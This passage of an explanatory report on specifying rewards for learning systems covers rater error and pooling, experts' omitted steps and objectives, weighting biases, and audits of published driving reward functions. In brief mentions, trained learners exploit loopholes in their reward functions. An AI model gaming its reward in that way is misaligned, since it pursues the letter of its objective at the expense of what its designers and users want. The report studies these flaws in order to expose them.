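Training is more practical, but people have to be able to apply it to tasks whose rewards the designer doesn't know. In a follow-up, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then asked them to compare the routes of a spaceship with different rewards. Training in summed reward carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people, and participants trained in regret did report more trouble concentrating. Regret training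 also had less room to improve answers, because untrained people's answers already fitted the regret formula fairly well, and better than the answers of people trained in summed reward fitted that formula.

Training people to judge behaviour in the original game by summed reward made their answers fit that formula but led to worse reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the reward functions were worse because the formula can't identify the right one. If they are right, persuading people to follow a formula doesn't help when the formula leaves the reward undetermined.

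The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and reworded the question for the others as either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to bring answers closer to a third formula, based on how much a clip changes the expected return. This wording had a significant effect only on how well the answers fitted the regret formula.

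Most of these experiments had nine or ten people per group, so the results are tentative. The significance tests also treat one person's answers as independent of each other, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A bigger question is whether training changes what people want as well as how they express it. For example, a passenger who learns to judge a drive by its immediate outcomes might start to want something different from the drive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended training to leave people's wishes unchanged, but they had told participants what the rewards were, so their experiments don't show whether it would.

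### Pooling, weighting and discussion

Some errors come from people answering inconsistently, and collecting more answers helps with these. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies from language models and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had originally called one reply only slightly better.

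In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests several ways to reduce rater error, as open research questions. Researchers could give more weight to confident answers, or to people whose confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. They could also combine several people's answers, let people discuss a case before they rate it, and give them more time to think, even if they then rate fewer cases.

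Pooling helps only if people are right more often than not. If seven raters make mistakes independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time. People who have all read the same false warning about slippery ground would therefore do worse as a group than individually. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, list other distortions that could affect many raters in the same way. Irrelevant alternatives can change people's preferences, their estimates can shift towards a number they saw first, and they may stop looking once they find an acceptable option.

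Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested pooling judgments and discussion with both people and language models as judges. Across their experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Group accuracy under weighted voting, the best of the group methods, rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Because individuals gained 16.3 percentage points and groups gained 19.5, the debate probably accounted for most of the groups' improvement.

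The effect of discussion depended on the panel's makeup. In panels whose members were alike, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. The judges who were right did so even when they had been more confident beforehand. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. The judges were assessing factual claims, so the results may not carry over to judging how a car drives.

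Some of the evidence on weighting choices by confidence comes from language models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to choose between replies and trained a larger model on its choices. On a combined test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the larger model scored 67.7% when trained on the 30% of choices in which the small model was most confident, 65.9% when trained on all of the small model's choices, and 64.4% when trained on human choices. People's confidence might be a better or worse guide than a model's.

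*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to inconsistent raters and to questions whose answers change with the wording. A stricter version discards both, which risks losing some genuine preferences. Neither version would catch the person who thinks stable ground is slippery, because that person could give the same wrong answer every time.

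## Experiments on what domain experts and novices leave out

Surgeons seem better suited than patients to specify what a surgical robot should aim for because they know far more about what makes an operation go well, but this assumes they can put that knowledge into words. Psychologists and decision researchers have tested for decades whether skilled people can do this, but not with reward functions. Their participants gave instructions to other people or chose between options such as business schools. Applying the results to reward functions is therefore an inference, and it is safer for some findings than for others.

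### Experts and beginners as instructors

Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by Abstraction*, asked experts and beginners to explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Keil (2022), whose blog post *Expertise* summarises the paper, reports that novices taught by beginners did better at first. When some of the novices moved on to a different but related task, those taught by experts did better. Novices taught by experts also improved more when they repeated the original task, though they had more room to improve.

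For reward functions, the related task is probably the better guide, because a reward function has to work in situations nobody mentioned. Descriptions had the same advantage over instructions in the mushroom experiment. But someone still has to turn the expert's abstractions into something measurable. For example, a driving instructor's advice to "drive defensively" applies at more junctions than "brake now", but sensors can't measure defensiveness.

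Experts are also poor judges of what their listeners need. In work published in 1999, Hinds found that experts were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would take to complete a task, and that techniques meant to correct their underestimates helped little. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* describes a more general form of the problem, in which people's own knowledge consistently distorts their estimates of what others know.

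Experts also can't easily tell when an explanation is incomplete. *The Curse of Expertise* reports that expertise makes people more confident that they can explain things, and that they are surprised by gaps in their understanding when they try. Highly educated people judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but were overconfident about topics related to their degree subject. So a physician may sincerely but wrongly say that a list of requirements is complete. A human novice can fill a gap by asking a question or using common sense, but a learning algorithm has only the reward it was given.

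### Steps that surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching trainees to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons in detail, used the interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, and checked the recordings against both to count what the surgeons had left out.

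| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three experts had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. They knew they were being filmed, and the researchers had told them to be as thorough as possible. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to years of practice, which make a skill automatic, so that experts lose conscious access to parts of it.

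The percentages depend on the checklist. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for the procedure, so they relied on the same three surgeons and a single interviewer. The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others, and the percentages fit 16.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improved on this by recruiting three more surgeons to help set the standard. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. While teaching it, experts left out an average of 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

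Only some of these omissions would damage a reward function. Sutton and Barto would leave the method out anyway, so an expert's failure to explain how to turn the camera may not make the reward function worse. The missing decisions are more serious because many contain a standard of good performance. The colonoscopy list includes judging how hard to push without causing harm, and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. A reward function without these standards would be incomplete, like one for a car that ignored comfort.

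Researchers in both studies tried to recover the missing steps through *cognitive task analysis*, a structured interview about the thinking behind a task. In the colonoscopy study, the interviewer reviewed the recordings and asked each surgeon about the decisions and the difficult parts. In the 2014 study, surgeons described about 40% of the 46 steps while teaching, 44% when they simply recalled the procedure, and 66% when the interviewer prompted them. Even with prompts, the average surgeon left out about a third of the steps.

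Such interviews take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise, and their own analysis took about 30 hours. It is also less clear how much the extra steps help learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on these interviews raised learning by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. But Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier trials had changed both the source of the content and the design of the lessons at once, so some of the gain may have come from better lesson design.

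### Objectives that people forget

Surgeons were describing a procedure with a fairly settled purpose. People might describe their own aims more fully, since nobody else knows them as well. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested this with business students, who wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down.

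| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Already written down | Recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA course, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA course, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The internship students had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and a real choice to make that term.

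The students also considered the missing objectives important. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five percent had not written down the objective they now ranked first. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

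The master list may have suggested objectives to participants, but they didn't rate everything on it as important. Bond and colleagues added an invented objective, about mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it averaged only 2.9. Because that objective appeared only at the rating stage, it can't show how many irrelevant items people would have ticked. Participants were also generous when they matched their own objectives to the master list, which biased the results in the opposite direction by making their original lists look more complete than they were. One participant counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same as making good networking contacts.

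Having already made a decision doesn't seem to help people list their objectives much, although making a choice once is far short of expertise. Most of the MBA students had chosen their course fairly recently and still forgot half of their reasons. In Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, 141 students who had already picked an internship listed 6.2 objectives on average, and 154 who were still choosing listed 6.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

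Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software for about an hour each about what the new company should achieve. He prompted them with categories such as customers, shareholders and society, and later sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. When the executives saw the full list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. This is a demanding standard, because it measures each person against everything that 12 people thought of, but a single domain expert who has to specify a reward function for a whole hospital is in a similar position.

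Some objectives on the longer list may not belong in a reward function. Bond and colleagues counted both ends and means, and some of the forgotten objectives were probably means. "Enhances my resume", for example, may matter only because it leads to a job. Rewards for means can mislead a learner, so a designer who recovers forgotten objectives also has to separate the ends from the means.

### Prompts for a longer list

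When Bond and colleagues asked 94 students why they had forgotten objectives for choosing a poster, about half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and another 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data by sorting each person's objectives into four categories. In the first MBA study, people had written down 2.60 objectives from the category they covered best, compared with the 1.84 expected if they had remembered objectives evenly across categories. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the category a person covered best would come out above average even if their memory worked at random.

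The tests of remedies are better evidence. In the largest test, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a statement that people usually miss more than half of their important objectives and can find more with a little effort.

| Request | Objectives added, on average | People who added any |
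|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Told that people miss half; add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Same, with four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |
| Same, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Same, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Same, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |

Simply asking people to check their list, which is probably what most designers would think of, barely helped. Setting a high target worked best, although people who had to find nine more objectives found about five. The additions averaged 7.2 out of 9 in importance, within a tenth of a point of the objectives people had listed at first.

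In another experiment, with 158 MBA students, seeing sample objectives made people miss more of their own. Those who saw four samples before they started later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for people who got no help. Bond and colleagues suspect that the samples drew people's attention to similar objectives and away from the rest. People given categories at the start wrote more items but missed just as many objectives. Categories did help 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, who received them after an unaided attempt. The students' coverage of their relevant objectives rose from about 44% to 57%, though part of that was presumably due to having a second try.

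A form that shows a physician a few examples before asking for objectives may therefore get a worse list than a blank page. Bond and colleagues advise letting people write their own list first, then challenging them to double it, and showing them any master list only at the end. They did not test whether longer lists lead to better decisions.

### Weights that ignore the range

Once the list exists, someone has to weight it. Decision analysts often score each option from 0 for the worst on offer to 10 for the best, separately for each attribute, and then multiply the scores by weights. Under this method the gap between worst and best is always 10 points, whether the options differ by $200 or by $20,000. The weight therefore has to shrink when the options are close together:

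corrected weight ∝ original weight × (range on offer ÷ range the person had in mind)

People tend not to make this correction. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, illustrates what can go wrong using the example of a buyer who weights price at 0.7 and three other attributes at 0.1 each.

| Attribute | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
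| Price | $16,100 (score 0) | $16,000 (5) | $15,900 (10) |
| Miles per gallon | 26 (10) | 23 (2.5) | 22 (0) |
| Performance | 8 (10) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Style | 7 (10) | 5 (3.3) | 4 (0) |

With these weights, the Cavalier wins with 7.0 points, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, evidently a slip.) The buyer has given up the car that is best in every other respect to save $200.

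Suppose that when the buyer called price important, they were thinking of cars that differ by up to $8,000 in price, 20 miles per gallon in fuel economy, and 10 points in performance and style. The corrected weights are then proportional to

price: 0.7 × 200/8,000 = 0.0175
fuel: 0.1 × 4/20 = 0.02
performance and style: 0.1 × 3/10 = 0.03 each

These add up to 0.0975, so price gets 0.0175/0.0975, or 18% of the total weight. The Accord now wins, with 8.2 points against 2.4 and 1.8.

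*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for weights. People who directly rated each attribute's importance ignored the range. In the swing method, people judge how much it would be worth to move each attribute from its worst value on offer to its best. In the trade-off method, they say how much of one attribute they would give up for a given gain in another. With both of these methods, people adjusted their weights to the range, but not enough. On a scale where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount, Monat gives Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also found that swing and trade-off weights responded more to the range than direct ratings.

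An adjustment of 0.62 may not be enough. In the car example, it would lower the weight on price only to 0.51, and the Cavalier would still score higher, with 5.1 points to 4.9.

Monat argues instead that people have a general sense of how important price is and are reluctant to change it. He would therefore leave their weights alone and extend the price scale to run from the worst price they can imagine to the best. This is appealing if people have a stable range in mind, but *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that weights based on people's own intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges.

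In a reward function, this error could appear when a designer rescales each quantity by how much it varies in training. Suppose a passenger gives journey time a high weight, thinking of half-hour delays, but trips in the simulator differ by only 30 seconds. The designer attaches the full weight to those 30 seconds. If the car then drives on real roads with the same reward per second, a half-hour delay is penalized 60 times as heavily as the passenger intended, and the car may take serious risks to avoid it. Asking for a trade-off in fixed units, such as dollars per minute, would avoid the rescaling, provided that people can answer the question.

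Their answers to trade-off questions can also be biased. Someone has to choose the attribute against which people trade all the others, and Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* that this choice significantly affected the weights derived from 336 people's trade-offs about apartments. Asking each person to trade against both their most important and their least important attribute reduced the bias. Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which swing weighting gave less important attributes more than their true weight and more important ones less.

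### Weights that grow when an objective is split

The level of detail in a list also changes the weights people assign. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described with three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives spelled out in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that inferred weights from people's judgements of whole options.

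*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers an explanation. People start by dividing the weight equally among the items they are shown, then adjust towards their true preferences but stop too soon. Suppose a passenger's true weights are 60% for safety, 20% for speed and 20% for comfort, and the passenger always stops halfway. With three items, each starts at 33.3%, so safety ends up with (33.3 + 60)/2 = 46.7%. Now a designer replaces comfort with gentle braking, gentle cornering and a quiet cabin, each with a true weight of 6.7%. Each of the five items starts at 20%, so safety falls to (20 + 60)/2 = 40%, while the total for comfort rises from 26.7% to 40%.

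| | True weight | Stated weight, comfort as one item | Stated weight, comfort split in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60% | 46.7% | 40% |
| Speed | 20% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Comfort, total | 20% | 26.7% | 40% |

Comfort now counts as much as safety, although the passenger's wishes haven't changed. This can reverse the choice between two drives. For example, a cautious drive might score 10 for safety, 5 for speed and 2 for comfort, while a smoother, riskier one scores 6, 5 and 8. With comfort as one item, the cautious drive wins by 6.5 to 6.3. If comfort is split and each part gets the same score as comfort did overall, the riskier drive wins by 6.6 to 5.8.

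This is a problem for anyone who has used prompts to get a longer list, because the new objectives may fall mostly under one heading. The risk may be greater with domain experts, who can presumably divide their own subject more finely than other subjects. An anaesthetist might list six aspects of pain relief but cover the burden on the patient's family in a single line.

The 2007 paper behind this explanation proposes a statistical correction, which estimates how far people's answers lean towards equal weights and removes the lean.

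A designer could also ask for weights on the three broad headings before dividing each one. In the example, that gives safety a weight of 46.7%, which is better than 40% but still well short of the 60% the passenger wanted.

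## How reinforcement learning specialists design rewards

Reinforcement learning specialists have an advantage over surgeons, passengers and people who train virtual dogs because they know that a learner adds up its rewards over time. To see how specialists use that knowledge, Booth and colleagues asked 24 of them about their most recent reward function, then watched 30 people write a reward function.

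### What specialists report doing

All 24 people in the survey had designed a reward function in the past year, at two US universities or in the AI research divisions of two large companies. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. They trained a learner on a draft, looked at the result, changed the draft and trained again. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function, and 15 had added shaping.

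To judge a draft reward function, 18 people watched the trained learner and 15 plotted its performance. Only two scored example trajectories, which can show without any training that a reward function scores a crash higher than staying parked. Seven people had seen a learner exploit a loophole and had changed the reward function to close it.

### Thirty people and four numbers

For the observed sessions, Booth and colleagues used a task that Singh, Lewis and Barto devised in 2009. A learner spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each step it can move, eat or drink. Eating stops hunger for one step, but the learner can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking ends thirst, which returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

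The reward function assigns a number to each of four states, in this order: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Writing down the aim directly gives [0, 0, 1, 1], which rewards the agent whenever it is not hungry. Every available algorithm could learn from this function.

Participants had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm, and the algorithm's settings, including the discount factor. They had to train at least three learners, and a chart showed how long each one went without hunger. They earned $40, plus $10 if their final choice ranked in the top ten.

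A participant could qualify as an expert in the study just by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Seventeen of the experts were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher.

The researchers tested a submitted reward function by calculating the best policy under it and checking whether that policy avoided hunger as well as possible. If the policy didn't, even an agent that learned perfectly from that reward function would have fallen short.

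| Position of food and water | Valid, 6-by-6 grid (12 people) | Valid, 4-by-4 grid (18 people) | Valid, all 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent corners | 10 | 15 | 83% |
| Opposite corners | 4 | 10 | 47% |

Participants knew that the positions would vary and that their reward function had to work for all of them, but 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted a function that did not. The researchers switched to the smaller grid after watching the first 12 people struggle, so the 53% depends partly on the mix of grid sizes.

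The study shows that training in reinforcement learning doesn't prevent these errors. It can't show whether the training reduces them, because it had no comparison group of lay people or domain experts.

### Ranking situations instead of adding up rewards

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and 83% talked about how good or bad each situation was. Participant P25 assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both, reasoning that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. This is a reasonable ranking of the four situations, but the policy that earns the most reward under it is to stand by the water and drink forever.

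The sums show why. Suppose that drinking at every step keeps thirst away. A learner that never leaves the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over the 200 steps. If the food is in the opposite corner of the 4-by-4 grid, the walk takes nine steps. The chance of arriving without becoming thirsty is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

On the other 61% of trips, the learner becomes thirsty on the way and can't eat. It then loses 1 at every step until it returns to the water and drinks.

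Even the successful trips don't pay. A learner that arrives without thirst eats ten times on average before thirst stops it. After nine of those meals it is neither hungry nor thirsty, which earns 1 each time. After the last it is thirsty, which costs 0.35. It then walks nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty, at a cost of 1 per step:

9 × 1 − 0.35 − 9 × 1 = −0.35

The meals and the walk back take 19 steps, during which drinking would have earned 19 × 0.3 = 5.7. Leaving the food before thirst returns doesn't make the trip worthwhile either. But if the food is only three steps from the water, the walk back takes 3 steps instead of 9, and the trip is barely worthwhile without discounting. P25's function can therefore look correct in one layout and fail in another.

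The function [−1, −0.9, −0.95, 1] ranks the situations in the same order as P25's, but it leads the learner to the food. Nineteen steps of drinking now total −17.1, while the meals and the walk back total only −0.95. P25's ranking was therefore not the problem, because what the learner does also depends on the size of the rewards and how often it collects each one.

A good reward function can even contradict the intuitive ranking of states. For a version of the task without a time limit, Singh and colleagues found that the reward function [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] performed best. Once the learner has eaten, this function gives it more reward when it is thirsty than when it isn't.

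Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and doing so didn't guarantee a valid reward function. Participant P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the learner to stay at the water. P23 then submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives 0.5 for that situation and fails when the food and water are in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues think this neglect of accumulation is the main cause of the invalid functions, and they note that lay people who reward a learner step by step are similarly short-sighted. The worked example supports their explanation, but ranking situations doesn't always lead to an invalid function. Twenty-five people ranked situations and 14 submitted valid functions, so at least nine did both.

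### Why trial runs missed the errors

The computer chose new positions for the food and water each time a participant trained a learner. Four of the 12 possible arrangements put them in opposite corners, where a reward function was most likely to fail. A participant who trained only one learner on their final reward function therefore had a two in three chance of not seeing it tested in that arrangement.

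The 30 participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. Half of the participants identified a specific fault at least once before making a change, but others were guessing. P28 described a choice as "some arbitrary small value". All but one participant added shaping, although the task didn't need it. This habit may come from harder problems, where a sparse reward often fails.

The researchers also tested whether participants had discarded a better reward function than the one they submitted. They trained three standard algorithms on every function each person had tried. Of 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a function that did clearly better with at least one of the algorithms. For example, when the DDQN algorithm was trained on one of P20's rejected functions, the learner was not hungry for about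 28 of the 200 steps on average during training, compared with 0.2 steps for the function P20 submitted.

Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfitted* if it works well with the algorithm and settings its designer used but poorly with others. They borrow the term from statistics, where an overfitted model fits its training data too closely and fails on new data.

The test for overfitting was loose. A rejected reward function counted as better than the submitted one if it gained four extra steps without hunger per 200-step run with any one of the three algorithms. When the researchers averaged performance over all three instead, the count fell to 11 of 24. They also didn't use the algorithm settings that participants had chosen. The result therefore doesn't show that the submitted functions worked better in the settings where people had tuned them, which the definition of overfitting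 requires, and some people may simply have picked a worse function.

### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

Computer experiments provide better evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 reward functions for the same task, leaving out some that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten learners on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the functions by how long the learners avoided hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. Separately, they compared four algorithms on 107 functions that participants had written.

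| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The learning rate sets how much each new experience changes the learner's estimates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both settings put the functions in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. At 0.07, the two settings rank a pair of functions in the same order only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

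Some of the differences were very large. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the learner was not hungry for an average of 47 steps per run when the discount factor was 0.8, and six when it was 0.99. The averages come from 1,000 repetitions, so chance can't explain the difference.

Chance probably explains part of the low correlations, because each ranking used only ten learners per function. For instance, when the researchers repeated the training 1,000 times with a discount factor of 0.8, the function that had originally ranked first scored about 87,700, while another function, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], scored about 107,300. With more repetitions, the rankings would probably have agreed somewhat better.

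That second function ignores thirst. It gives one reward for being hungry and a higher one for not being hungry, so it ranks policies exactly as the aim does. It came first with a discount factor of 0.99, and in the longer tests it did at least as well as the original winners at 0.8 and 0.5. At the higher learning rate, a function with shaping did better. For two of the four algorithms compared, [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best of the 107 functions. Rewarding only what people want was often the safest choice on this task, but almost none of the participants did so.

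Overfitting also makes research results harder to interpret. If a team tunes a reward function while using algorithm A and then reports that A beats B, A's advantage may come from the tuning. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward function, a fixed one that states the problem and an adjustable one that aids learning.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

In the grid world, the researchers know the correct answer, so they can prove that a reward function is wrong. But a student with an hour may make mistakes that a research team would catch. Published reward functions are better evidence of what specialists produce when they have time and a reputation to protect, although there is no known correct answer to check a driving reward against.

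Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail and asked their authors for missing information. They then applied eight checks. A reward function that fails one of the first four has a flaw, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Question | Result |
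|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward function give hints about how to drive, without a guarantee that they are harmless? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Order of preference | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | How often may the car crash before parking becomes the better choice? | All 9 tolerated far too many crashes |
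| Loopholes | Does the trained car's bad behaviour earn it more reward? | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out something people care about? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same thing twice, such as crash damage and repair bills? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the team adjust the reward function to improve the learner's results? | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
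| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward function, discount factor, length of a time step or conditions for ending a drive? | 9 of 10 papers |

The hints included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, turning the steering wheel and even having the turn signal on. Like rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane, these score the means of driving well rather than the result.

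Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy. Only three reported the return their cars achieved. Without the return, readers can't easily tell whether a car drove badly because it had learned poorly or because the reward function rewarded bad driving.

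Leaving out the length of a time step matters because many of these functions reward the car at every step. One function gives up to 1 per step for driving at the right speed and deducts 1 for a crash. At ten steps per second, the crash penalty cancels out a tenth of a second of good driving. If each step lasted a second, the same penalty would cancel out a full second.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the task reward, and they may revise the task reward if watching the car changes their view of what they want. Knox and colleagues object when designers change the definition of the problem because the current algorithm has trouble solving it.

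### How many crashes a reward function accepts

The third check looks for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. One of the nine functions is for a car turning at an intersection. It deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, deducts 10 for a collision and gives 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful turn takes four seconds, or 20 time steps, and so returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1. If p is the probability of a successful turn, turning and waiting are equally good when

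−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The function therefore prefers turning to waiting even if 16% of turns end in a collision. Each turn covers about 20 metres, so this works out at one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

The strictest of the nine comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and allows a crash every 1.02 kilometres. Its collision penalty rises with the square of the car's speed. The table compares these two functions with four others. Two of them, CIRL's and the one published with CARLA, are for town driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator.

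| Driving task | Success | Parked | Crash halfway | Parking is better if crashes come more often than every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds (LeTS-Drive) | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 1.02 km |
| Intersection | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.11 km |
| Town (CARLA) | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | Never better |
| Town (CIRL) | 36,000 | 0 | 16,900 | Never better |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | −50 | 602 | Never better |
| Highway | 1,358 | 0 | 674 | Never better |

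(The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in LeTS-Drive. This is evidently a slip, since its final result of 1.02 kilometres requires −2,342.)

The last four functions reward the car for speed or distance, so it earns hundreds or thousands of points before it crashes. According to Knox and colleagues, CARLA's function gives 1 point per metre and deducts only 0.00002 for a total wreck, plus 2 if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane. A car that crashes ten metres before its destination therefore loses only about 12 of its 1,003 points. For parking to score higher than driving whenever a car crashes more than once in 10,000 drives, the crash penalty would have to be about 10 million. CIRL's paper is the only one of the ten that fully described its learning problem, so a complete description doesn't guarantee a sensible reward function.

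For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers have police-recorded collisions. None of the nine reward functions requires a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Even under LeTS-Drive's function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable.

The exact distances depend on speed and route length, which Knox and colleagues often had to estimate. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. These details don't change the result for the functions that rank a crash above parking, because no plausible change in speed or route would make up a gap of hundreds of points.

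A stronger objection is that parking may not be an option. In the highway task, the car could never drive slower than 40 kilometres per hour, so Knox and colleagues compared a crash with not sending the car out at all. All nine functions also give more reward to a successful drive than to a crash. A learner that can drive without crashing will therefore still prefer to do so if it loses no other reward by driving safely. The low penalties matter when a safer drive is slower, or when the car can't yet drive safely and someone has to decide whether it should drive at all. The audit can't show how many crashes these functions caused, because it shows only what they would reward.

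### Later evidence

Later reviews of driving rewards have found similar problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers often define terms such as comfort or progress vaguely, combine conflicting aims too simply and tailor reward functions to a single use. It calls for a framework for checking reward functions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists, among the reward terms in use, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also collect.

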